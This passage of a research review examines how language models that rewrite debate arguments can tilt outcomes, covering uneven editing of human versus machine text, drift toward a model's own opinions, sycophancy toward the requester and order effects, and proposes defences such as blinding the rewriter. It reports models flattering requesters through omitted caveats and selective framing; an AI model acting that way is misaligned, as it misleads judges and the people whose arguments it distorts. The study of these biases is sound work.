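*Variation is the Key* (2026) reports an even larger gap. DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o-mini rewrote two answers to each of 400 questions, one written by a person and one by a model. The rewrites differed from the originals by an average score of about 0.34 for the human answers and 0.009 for the model answers.

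Results are weaker on a large collection of news articles. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2025) pairs *New York Times* articles with versions by six models, for a total of more than 73,000 texts. In *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a Raidar-style detector scored between 0.53 and 0.85 on these texts, depending on how much change counted as a sign of human writing. The best score was only slightly above the roughly 0.79 that a detector would get by labeling every text machine-written, since about six in seven were.

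The amount of editing also varies with the kind of text. *Learning to Rewrite* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that the amount of editing that best separates human from machine text differed between fields. Training a small Llama model to change human text more and machine text less made this threshold more consistent across fields and the detector more accurate. Training might also be able to narrow the gap in editing between human and machine text, but a model could do this by making needless changes to machine text.

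### A model's own text and other models' text

The 2025 dataset paper proposed that a model would edit its own text even less than another model's. To test this, the researchers had each of the six models rewrite the same text and guessed that the one that changed it least had written it. These guesses scored only 0.05 to 0.09 out of 1, depending on the settings. Naming the same model every time would score about 0.05, so there was almost no sign that models edit their own text less than other models' text. One model may have edited nearly everything more lightly than the others did.

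The Raidar results are similar. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, the detector recognised text by Llama 2 better than text by GPT-3.5, on code, reviews and abstracts. In a debate between two models, the rewriter may therefore edit its own argument about as much as the other model's. Unequal editing is a larger risk in debates between a person and a model.

There are two explanations for why human text changes more. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model treats machine text as high-quality and so finds less to fix. That would be a form of self-preference, although one that extends to other models. Zhou and colleagues give a geometric explanation that involves no judgement of quality. They imagine all the texts a model tends to write as a region in a larger space of texts, and describe a rewrite as

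R(x) = Π(x) + e

where Π(x) is the point in the region closest to the original x, and e is a small random change. A machine text starts inside the region and hardly moves. A human text usually starts outside and has to move further. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) describes the pattern in much the same way. A machine text and its rewrite are roughly interchangeable, while a human text shifts towards the model's style.

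Models that are biased against their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, could help decide between these explanations. If judgement drives the editing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should change its own text more than equally good text by other models, but if the geometric explanation is right, it should still change its own text very little. In that case, a less biased judge would not make a fairer rewriter, because any rewriter pulls human text towards its own way of writing.

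### What happens to human arguments

Abdulhai and colleagues studied in detail what models change in human arguments. They used the ArgRewrite essays, which 86 students had drafted and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same first drafts and comments to three models, with five kinds of instruction: improve the essay generally, make only necessary edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. The students' own revisions show how much change the comments called for.

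The models changed the text far more than the students did. When students revised, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made general improvements, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3 on a divergence measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that changed meaning least, averaged 0.48 on general improvements, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

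Pronouns matter in an argument because "I" and "we" often introduce personal experience. One student compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future* and added that the technology was being tested as they wrote. When Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded the essay, it removed both details and wrote that futuristic fiction was becoming "a tangible reality".

The models also changed conclusions when told to correct only the grammar. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed a student's reason for doubting self-driving cars, it also changed what the student was asking for. The edited version said that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages, which turns the student's doubt about the cars into a plan for adopting them.

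In a map of the essays' meanings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. This could come from the models' bias towards that position rather than a reaction to human writing. If so, a rewriter would do more damage to arguments for the side it is biased against, whoever wrote them.

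Writers may not object to such changes. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as those who wrote without one. Their essays were also 69% more likely to take no side than essays written without a model. A debater's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the original voice or position.

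People wrote all the original essays, so this study does not show how the same models would have edited a model's essay. The detection studies compare edits to human and model-written text, but they measure only how much the text changed, not how the changes affected an argument.

### A debate between a person and a model

Suppose that a baker argues for closing Mill Street to cars, and a model argues against it. The rewriter edits both lightly.

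> **Baker, before:** I run the bakery on Mill Street. When they shut the road for the fair, I sold out by eleven, and I knew half the queue by name. We should do this every day.

> **Baker, after:** Closing Mill Street benefits local businesses. During the fair, a bakery on the street sold out by 11 a.m. The street should close permanently.

> **Model, before:** Closing Mill Street would divert delivery vehicles onto School Lane and lengthen bus journeys. A weekend closure would limit both effects.

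> **Model, after:** Closing Mill Street would divert delivery vehicles onto School Lane and lengthen bus journeys. Closing it only at weekends would limit both effects.

The edit leaves the model's argument almost unchanged, but it removes the baker from the human's argument while keeping the baker's figures. The judge no longer knows that the claim comes from someone who was there and who would profit from the closure. The edit also cuts the regulars in the queue, who suggested that the trade came from local people and not only from visitors to the fair. The new opening sentence claims more than one good morning at one bakery can support, which makes it easy for the model to rebut.

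Suppose the two sides started even and the lost detail was worth 0.2 in persuasive strength. The tilt against the baker is then 0.2, which lowers the baker's chance of winning from 50% to 45%.

Heavier editing could have the opposite effect. The rewriter might put the baker's conclusion first, explain why a crowded street helps a shop and remove an irrelevant sentence. If these changes add 0.5 and losing the detail still subtracts 0.2, the baker gains 0.3. The model's argument was already tidy, so it might gain only 0.1. The tilt is then 0.2 in the baker's favour, and the baker's chance of winning rises to 55%. In both versions, the rewriter changes the human text more than the machine text, so edit distance is not a measure of which side benefits.

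Some of this gain may be desirable if the baker had a good case but organised it badly. But if the rewriter adds reasoning the baker never offered, it is arguing for the baker. Swapping the authors' names between runs would not reveal either effect, because both come from the texts.

### How readers rate polished and original text

Which effect is larger depends on the readers, and the best evidence on opinion writing favours the polished text. In the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, each reader saw paragraphs written with AI and paragraphs written by people alone, and those written with AI moved opinions slightly more. Huber and Niklaus also preferred most of the rewrites in their blind comparison. If debate judges react in the same way, unequal editing would tend to help the human side, the opposite of the effect expected from self-preference. But the AI help often included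 writing new material, so a rewriter that only restates arguments would probably make less difference.

Other comparisons are less favourable to machine prose. In *A Perceptual Bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), about 54% of evaluators preferred a human-written piece to an AI-written one, and about 25% preferred the AI piece. The study compared only one pair of texts, so the result may reflect those two pieces more than human and machine writing in general. The evaluators' reasons are more informative. Some who preferred the human piece mistook its digressions for smooth logic, and some who thought the AI piece at least as good mistook its invented evidence for real data.

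Readers' training can reverse their preference between human and AI writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared literary excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by models that had received only instructions and examples. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts, with odds of about eight to one on writing quality. The 516 general readers leaned toward the AI excerpts, choosing them in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Fiction differs greatly from debate, but the gap suggests that a rewriter tested on the general public could affect a panel of specialists differently.

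Readers also notice when an argument loses its examples and stories. In *ARGUS* (2026), people compared arguments that GPT-5 mini had written on 30 propositions using five methods. They often described the arguments that the model had repeatedly refined as clear but rather flat, while analogies and vivid narration seemed to make others more persuasive. The paper suggests that model judges put more weight than people do on complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence. If so, a model judge used to check the rewriter might approve the new version of the baker's argument and miss what a human judge would find lacking. However, all the arguments were machine-written, and nobody removed a story from an otherwise identical argument, so the comparison does not show how many votes the queue added to the baker's argument.

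## Strengthening the side the requester favours

A rewriter may also favour a side because of who requested the rewrite. In a well-run debate, the requester is a program with no stake in the result. In other debates, it could be one of the debaters, or an organiser who has already told the same assistant which answer they expect. A sycophantic rewriter would strengthen the side the requester favours, and the human judge would see only two tidy arguments in the same style.

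In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the feedback task, the assistants were more positive about the same argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. An assistant that adjusts its comments this way might also adjust its edits.

### How a rewriter can learn the requester's preference

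The clearest cue to which side a requester favours is a stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both the American left and right. Some prompts included the user's opinion, some described the user's political group, and some did both. Three model judges then checked the comments for signs of bias.

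| What the prompt revealed about the user | Comment treated one side as the only defensible one | Comment left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The description of the group gave no view on the news item, yet all 13 models moved towards the view they would predict for such a person. The models that moved most for a group label tended to move least for a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, was among the most responsive to group labels but moved against stated opinions, so a test that only states an opinion would miss its tendency to favour the requester's presumed side.

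The wording of a request can matter as much as its content. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of expressing an opinion on factual questions with 14 models. The models responded most to how confidently the user stated the opinion, whom the user attributed it to, and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. Claims of expertise had little effect. If this carries over to rewriting, "as we both know, closing Mill Street would help the shops" would be more likely to bias the rewrite than "I am a traffic engineer". A request to "tidy up the case for closure and summarise the objections" also reveals a preference without stating an opinion.

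An assistant may draw on a view the requester revealed weeks earlier, because many assistants store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. They then asked models for advice on personal conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly. Adding a profile drawn from the student's conversations raised the share of replies that found no fault with that person by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. On political topics, explanations moved closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

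Stored notes can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief than the full conversation would. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user held such a belief. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without context, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it saw the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when it saw notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The notes tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's corrections. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%, so the effect may be larger on contested subjects than on factual ones.

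### Favour without a false sentence

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways a reply can agree with a user when it should not. The list excludes text a model writes on the user's behalf, because the model is not speaking for itself. That exclusion covers rewritten arguments, but each of the seven forms has a possible counterpart in a debate, shown in the right-hand column.

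| Form | In a reply to the user | In a rewritten debate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Endorses the user's claim | Calls the requester's case "well supported" |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant concern | Drops a caveat from the requester's argument and keeps the opponent's |
| Implicit agreement | Signals agreement through hedged or leading language | Calls one side's points "facts" and the other's "worries" |
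| Instability under pressure | Gives up a sound position without new reasons | Tilts the text further each time the requester complains |
| Certainty matching | Sounds as sure as the user, whatever the evidence | Makes the requester's tentative claims firm |
| Unwarranted deference | Leaves the user to make a judgement the model should make | Accepts the requester's account of what the opponent meant |
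| False balance | Hedges a correct claim to avoid dismissing people who are absent | Weakens one side's sound point so that the sides look even |

To see how this could work, compare two requests that differ only in whose side is "mine".

> **Request 1:** Rewrite both arguments in plain, neutral English and keep their content. *My argument:* Closing Mill Street would probably help the shops. Takings rose by 12% when the next town closed its high street, though it also opened a car park that year. *Their argument:* Closing Mill Street would send 140 delivery vans a day down School Lane, past the primary school.

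> **Request 2:** Rewrite both arguments in plain, neutral English and keep their content. *Their argument:* Closing Mill Street would probably help the shops. Takings rose by 12% when the next town closed its high street, though it also opened a car park that year. *My argument:* Closing Mill Street would send 140 delivery vans a day down School Lane, past the primary school.

A fair rewriter would treat the two requests alike. A sycophantic one might produce these versions:

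| Argument | When it is "mine" | When it is "theirs" |
|---|---|---|
| For closure | Closing Mill Street would help the shops. Takings rose by 12% when the next town closed its high street. | Closing Mill Street might help the shops. Takings rose by 12% when the next town closed its high street, but that town also opened a car park that year. |
| Against closure | Closing Mill Street would send 140 delivery vans a day past the primary school on School Lane. | Closing Mill Street could move some delivery traffic to School Lane. |

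None of the four texts misreports a fact. The favoured case for closure omits its caveat and the word "probably", so it sounds more certain than it should, and this distortion depends on who is asking. The weak paraphrase of the objection keeps the point but omits the number of vans and the school, the details most likely to worry a judge.

Suppose each argument gains 0.2 in persuasive strength when it supports the requester's side and loses 0.2 when it does not. The tilt towards closure is then 0.4 when a supporter of closure requests the rewrite and −0.4 when an opponent does. In an otherwise even debate, closure would win 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

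A rewrite can favour one side even if it keeps every point. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, marks a reply down if someone who read only the opening would come away with the user's preferred conclusion because the limitation appears later or in brackets. Moving the point about the car park into a closing parenthesis would have the same effect, and a checklist of points would not detect it.

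Models also build support for a user's account of a dispute. In the legal consultations of *DLawBench* (2026), models accepted the client's version of events without checking it and used their legal knowledge to defend it, and some invented support. An argument strengthened this way may look more professional to the judge than the original.

### The self-blinding study

The best measurement of the effect of "my side" comes from Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They prepared 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a shared kitchen, a loan or the custody of a child. For each, they took one set of facts and described it from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, under the headings "my side" and "their side", and asked which party the model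 would side with. Exchanging the headings and the order gave

60 disputes × 2 choices of the user's side × 2 orders = 240 prompts

The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025. Each had to answer "You" or "Them". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two words and averaged over the two orders. With A as one of the parties, their measure was

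gap = log-odds of siding with A when A is the user − log-odds of siding with A when A is the other party

This measure has the same form as the earlier measure of bias, but uses a verdict instead of a rewrite. A model that judged only the content would have a gap of zero. The average gap was 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise find even, half of its average gap (4.67) would give it a 99% chance of siding with whoever asked. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the other party in a minority of them, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in its average.

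Instructions did not remove the bias. The researchers told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they did not know this. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 with all three instructions. GPT-4.1's gap was between 2.5 and 6.6 with the last two, but telling it not to be sycophantic biased it against the user, with a gap of −5.94.

Christian and Mazor then put the same question to a fresh copy of the model, with randomly chosen letters in place of "my" and "their" ("Person D's side"). They showed the copy's answer to the original model, whose prompt still identified the user, and asked it for a final answer. Qwen followed the copy in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. The remaining sycophancy was much smaller than with any instruction, but still statistically significant.

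Both models followed the blinded copy more often when its answer favoured the user: 94% of the time versus 89% otherwise for Qwen, and 83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1. Qwen's overall rate of 85% is below both of its separate rates, so these figures cannot all describe the same set of cases. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the headings were still in the prompt and biased the model while it considered the copy's answer. A rewriting step can avoid this problem by using the blinded copy's text directly.

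The models did not arrange this blinding well on their own. When given the option, Qwen almost never called a copy of itself in these disputes. GPT-4.1 did so 20% to 70% of the time, but both models often gave the copy too little information.

A companion experiment on race and gender suggests that hiding information later in the same conversation does not fully blind a model to it. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. In one condition, they saw the full case, then a version without race or gender, and were told to consider only the second. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, but the answers were further from those of a truly blinded model than they were without the instruction. The average distance in log-odds rose from 1.34 to 3.81 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 7.25 for GPT-4.1. A rewriting step should therefore remove the requester's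 details before calling the rewriter.

The study measured agreement, not rewriting, so the gaps cannot be converted into a tilt. Both models are also now old.

### How preference training can amplify the favour

Preference training could make a model favour the requester more often if rewrites that do so score higher on average, as with any other trait. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, the increase depends on the reward gap (the average reward with the trait minus the average without it) and on how common the trait already is. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 added 5 percentage points because half the rewrites had the trait. If only 2% of rewrites favoured the requester, the same gap would add 0.4 points. Weak training is therefore unlikely to make a nearly fair rewriter much more biased. Strong training is less predictable, because rare rewrites with very high scores can determine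 the result.

The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of answers. Let P be the probability that raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average of log[P / (1 − P)] over all such pairs. Rare but strong preferences therefore count heavily. If P is 60% for nine pairs and 1% for the tenth pair, raters choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction. In rewriting, raters might firmly reject a blatant distortion, but they would rarely react as strongly to a missing caveat or a soft paraphrase, which is easy to overlook.

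Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the belief in the prompt. A debater who requests a rewrite and then rates it is in the same position, and also wants to win. Using independent raters who do not know which side made the request would separate the ratings from the requester's beliefs and motives.

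People's preferences for agreement may be weaker than this suggests. In three public collections of human preferences examined by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

A model judge's scoring instructions can also create pressure to favour the requester's side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values chosen as likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness or social harmony. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. Scoring a rewriter on how well it "supports the author" could have a similar effect if only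 the requester counts as the author.

A possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that selective framing is hard to detect. In a rewritten argument, the detector would mainly have to find selective framing.

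### What editing experiments show

The closest evidence on rewriting comes from Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics, or to draft posts from short arguments, while preserving the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it moved them towards support on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated with the direction and size of its edits (0.41).

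The researchers then added a political viewpoint to the system prompt, and the edits shifted as expected. On abortion, the edits' movement towards support weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. So a cue in the prompt can change the direction of an edit even when the task is to preserve meaning.

However, the models edited single posts rather than both sides of a dispute, and the viewpoint did not come from a user who owned one of the texts. None of these studies included a requester-swap test, which would exchange "my" and "their" in the rewriting request.

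### Removing the requester from the prompt

The self-blinding study suggests a straightforward defence. A program collects one argument from each debater, replaces "my" and "their" with random letters, and shuffles the order. It then sends both texts to the rewriter in a new conversation, with the same instructions for every debate and no user profile or stored memory. The rewriter cannot respond to the requester's preference if it cannot infer it, but several cues to that preference can survive these steps.

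The arguments themselves may reveal who the requester is. If one debater submits both arguments, their own may be complete and the opponent's only a summary, and neutral labels would not fix that imbalance. References to an employer, a neighbourhood or a political group can also identify the requester. In the study by Fu and colleagues, group labels shifted the comments but left fewer visible signs of bias than opinions did, so a reviewer could easily miss the effect.

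The program should delete the requester's opinion, because attributing it to someone else is not enough to remove its influence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a false claim to factual questions that four recent models could answer correctly. The claim still influenced the models when it came from a neutral third party, though less than when it came from the user. A source described as credible influenced them far more than the user did. Changing "I think closure would help" to "an expert thinks closure would help" could therefore increase the opinion's influence.

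It also made little difference whether the models expected the user or only an independent grader to see the answer, so telling a rewriter that the requester will never read its output would probably not help much.

Blinding has an advantage over instructions against sycophancy, because such instructions can make a model less responsive in general. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added them, the models followed both users and reliable sources less often. Differences between models in how much they resist the user could also reflect general unresponsiveness. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. A rewriter that resists its requester might also ignore a legitimate correction, such as that takings rose by 2%, not 12%. With blinding, the debater can correct the figure in the argument before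 the rewriter sees it.

Letting each debater request their own rewrite would be a poor substitute. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for a model that tells both people in the same conflict that they are right. A rewriter like this might strengthen both arguments. The tilt could then be close to zero, but both texts would have drifted from what the debaters wrote, and the debater who expressed the stronger preference might gain more.

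The requester's preference can also affect the result after the rewriting, if the requester chooses which version the judge sees. Suppose a blinded rewriter is fair on average but its tilt varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2. A requester who generates four versions and keeps the most favourable will get an average tilt of about 0.2, enough to raise their side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The program therefore has to send the judge the first valid version, or choose among several by a rule fixed in advance.

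Hiding the requester's preference from a model does not remove the model's own opinions. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted posts without being told what any user wanted.

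## Order effects when one model rewrites both sides

When a model rewrites both arguments together, one has to come first, even if the model cannot tell who made the request. Shuffling the order evens out any advantage over many debates, but the order may still help one side in any one debate. No published study appears to have measured this effect for rewrites of opposing arguments. The closest evidence comes from models that summarise or judge several texts in one call.

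### Three kinds of order

In joint rewriting, the prompt gives the instructions and then the two original arguments, a and b. Most language models interpret each word using only the words before it, so a can affect how the model reads b, but not the reverse. The model then writes the first rewrite, a′, and continues to b′ with a′ in view:

P(a′, b′ | a, b) = P(a′ | a, b) × P(b′ | a, b, a′)

The first rewrite depends on the two originals, while the second also depends on the first rewrite.

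The input order is the order of the originals in the prompt, and the output order is the order in which the model writes the new versions. The two usually match, but the prompt can include an instruction to write the new versions in reverse. The reading order is the order in which the human judge sees the new versions, and a program can change it afterwards without changing the text.

The order in which the model receives the arguments could affect how it frames them. If the first argument uses the term "pedestrianising" Mill Street and the second uses "shutting the road", the model may use "pedestrianising" in both rewrites. The order in which the judge reads the rewrites could affect the verdict directly, since the judges at Brown University may have favoured the first speaker. If the judge reads the texts in the same order as the model received and wrote them, the effects of all three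 orders can add up or cancel out.

Output order matters if the first rewrite becomes a template for the second. Suppose a rewriter has to give these two arguments the same style and a similar length:

> **For closure:** Shut Mill Street. Kids could walk to school safely and the shops did great during the fair.

> **Against closure:** It should stay open. The 14 bus has no other route, disabled patients park outside the surgery, and the diversion goes past a nursery.

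It might produce the following versions:

| Argument | Case for closure written first | Case against closure written first |
|---|---|---|
| For closure | The town should close Mill Street. Children could walk to school safely, and shops traded well during the fair. | The town should close Mill Street. Children could walk to school safely, shops traded well during the fair, and the street would be quieter. |
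| Against closure | The town should keep Mill Street open. Buses use the road, and some patients need to park there. | The town should keep Mill Street open. The number 14 bus has no other route, disabled patients park outside the surgery, and the diversion would pass a nursery. |

When the model rewrites the short case first, it cuts the longer one to match. When it rewrites the longer case first, it pads the short one with a reason its author never gave. Suppose the short case supports closure, and that the cuts reduce the opponents' persuasive strength by 0.3 while the invented reason increases the supporters' by 0.1. In a debate that starts even, closure wins 57% of the time if the model rewrites its case first and 52% if the model rewrites it second. Closure gains in both orders, and the bias from order is the difference between the two gains, 0.2.

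### How earlier output affects later output

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) separately measured how a model's judgments are affected by what it has read and by what it has already written. They had five small open models give verdicts on 25 items, such as students' short answers or social media comments, in one prompt. They stopped the model just before a verdict and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the other items' texts changed 9–26%.

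Reordering the other items changed the first verdict in 4.0% of cases, compared with 9.9–11.8% for verdicts at the other positions tested. By analogy, the second of two rewrites would vary more with order than the first.

The analogy is loose, because a verdict is a single digit and a debate has two texts instead of 25. Larger models were also steadier. Regrouping the items at random changed 6–15% of decisions for models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and 11–22% for smaller ones. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, a 2025 paper on scoring search results, reports that GPT-4o scored passages in a batch much as it scored them one at a time, while Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro gave far lower scores in a batch to all but the passages at the very front.

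Sentence structure can carry over too. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave small models a sentence followed by the start of another. After a sentence such as "The woman gave the man the book", the models more often completed the next one with the same construction. The effect was stronger when the new sentence reused a noun from the old one, as two arguments about the same street would. Completions that copied the structure also repeated more of the earlier words and meaning.

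Such copying does harm when the pattern suits only one side. If the first rewrite contains only unconditional predictions, the model may shorten "the buses will be late unless the council finds another route" to "the buses will be late" in the second.

### One summary of opposing articles

Two recent studies of news summaries reached opposite conclusions about input order. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of articles about abortion. Each set had three articles of similar length, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each set in all six orders, so that every article appeared equally often in each position, and asked for a neutral overview of 150–220 words that fairly represented all sides.

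Ma compared each of the 240 overviews with its three sources using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning from a language model's representation of each word. Overviews were more similar to whichever source came first. The table shows η², the share of the variation in scores that position accounts for, and how much higher the average score was for the first source.

| Article's stance | η² | First minus second position | First minus third position |
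|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Neutral | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

The second and third positions did not differ significantly, so only the first article had an advantage. After correction for multiple tests, order had no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency. Ma attributes this pattern to the model adopting the first article's vocabulary and line of argument without copying its sentences. BERTScore cannot confirm this because it does not identify which words or ideas made the texts similar.

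Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no significant effect of article order. They gave 13 open models sets of three to nine political news articles on 181 events. Every set included left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the articles came either in random order or with one leaning first. The researchers compared each leaning-first order with the random order on five measures of fairness. None of the 195 tests was significant, and the average effect size (Cohen's d) was very small, at 0.061.

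Differences between the measures probably explain much of the disagreement. Ma asked whether a summary resembled the first article more than the others. Huang and colleagues scored the summary as a whole, and some of their measures ignore which side gains. One is the gap between the most and least represented leanings. Suppose a summary is 60% left-leaning, 10% centrist and 30% right-leaning when a left-leaning article comes first, and the left and right figures swap when a right-leaning article comes first. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so this measure would not detect the swap.

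Their comparisons with the source articles have a similar limitation because they average over all the sources. If the first article gains and the others lose, the average may hardly change. Xie and Alanwar observed the same problem in judging, where the models' overall agreement with human labels stayed nearly constant while many individual decisions changed.

The studies also used different models. Huang and colleagues tested the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, while Ma tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model also showed a fairly strong position bias as a judge in tests by Norman and colleagues, so it may be unusually sensitive to order.

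The size of an order effect can depend greatly on the model, even when the measure stays the same. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had seven models summarise sets of 90 tweets, with 30 from each of three dialect groups. When the White-aligned tweets came first, summaries by BART, a 2019 model, had a similarity of 0.64 to those tweets, compared with 0.41 and 0.45 for the other two groups. When the researchers mixed the tweets at random, the three scores were within 0.01 of one another. With Claude 3 Opus, the newest model in the study, similarity to any one group varied by at most 0.03 across all the arrangements.

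Newer models also tend to be less affected by order when they answer questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer between the four places in a multiple-choice list. Accuracy varied by 15.3 points for a small Qwen model and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek V4, a very large model, it varied by 8.1 points when the model answered directly and by 1.5 when it reasoned step by step first. A rewriter that plans both texts before writing either might show a smaller order effect, although rewriting, unlike a multiple-choice question, has no correct answer to reason towards.

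### A separate summary for each source

Joint rewriting produces one text per source, and a study of video summaries shares this feature. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, showed nine models two or four short videos at a time and asked for a separate summary of each. They then moved every video through every position. For most of the videos, coverage was the share of sentences in a human-written summary whose content also appeared in the model's version. For pairs, their measure of bias was the average of

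(coverage of second − coverage of first) / (coverage of second + coverage of first)

A negative value means that the first video got the fuller summary. If a model covers 60% of the reference for the first video and 45% for the second, the bias is about −14%. The results for the two commercial models were:

| Pairs of videos | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Household, under 1 minute | −15.0% | +17.9% |
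| Household, 1–2 minutes | +1.8% | −0.4% |
| Leisure, under 1 minute | +6.5% | −1.8% |
| Leisure, 1–2 minutes | +4.8% | +3.4% |
| Cooking | −1.8% | +2.5% |
| News (scored by matching phrases) | −0.3% | +0.1% |

On short household videos, the two models had strong biases in opposite directions, and both biases nearly vanished on longer household videos. Each row covers only 27 pairs, so some of the larger values may be due to chance. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the first text always benefits, or that one model's result holds for another.

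When GPT-5.4 summarized the second video less well, the summary was often vague rather than wrong. For example, one mentioned workers near a plaster machine but not that they were making plaster. In a debate, a rewrite with the same flaw would say that buses use the road but omit that the number 14 has no other route.

To test whether earlier summaries were causing the imbalance, Xu and colleagues showed one model all the videos but asked for only one summary per call. With four videos, coverage in the weakest position rose by 2.9 percentage points, though chance may explain part of the rise because the researchers picked that position for its low score. With two videos, coverage in the weaker position fell by 4.1 points, which gives no evidence that the first summary had been reducing coverage in the second. However, the model sometimes confused the videos' labels, which may have lowered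 the scores.

Details also leaked between summaries. The researchers checked suspicious sentences by hand and found material from another video in about 1.9% of summaries when the instructions came before the videos, and in 3.6% when they came after. A model can probably keep texts apart more easily than videos, but a leak would be more serious in a debate. If the point about the nursery appeared in the case for closure, the writer arguing for closure would seem to have conceded it.

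### Competition for space

The sources in a single overview share a fixed number of words, so a 200-word overview of two articles that uses 120 words on the first has 80 left for the second. Two rewrites of 150 words each have separate limits, so a model can keep every point on both sides. This is a reason to expect weaker order effects in joint rewriting than in summaries, at least for omissions. Debate arguments are also usually shorter than news articles, and *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that models were generally more sensitive to order in longer prompts.

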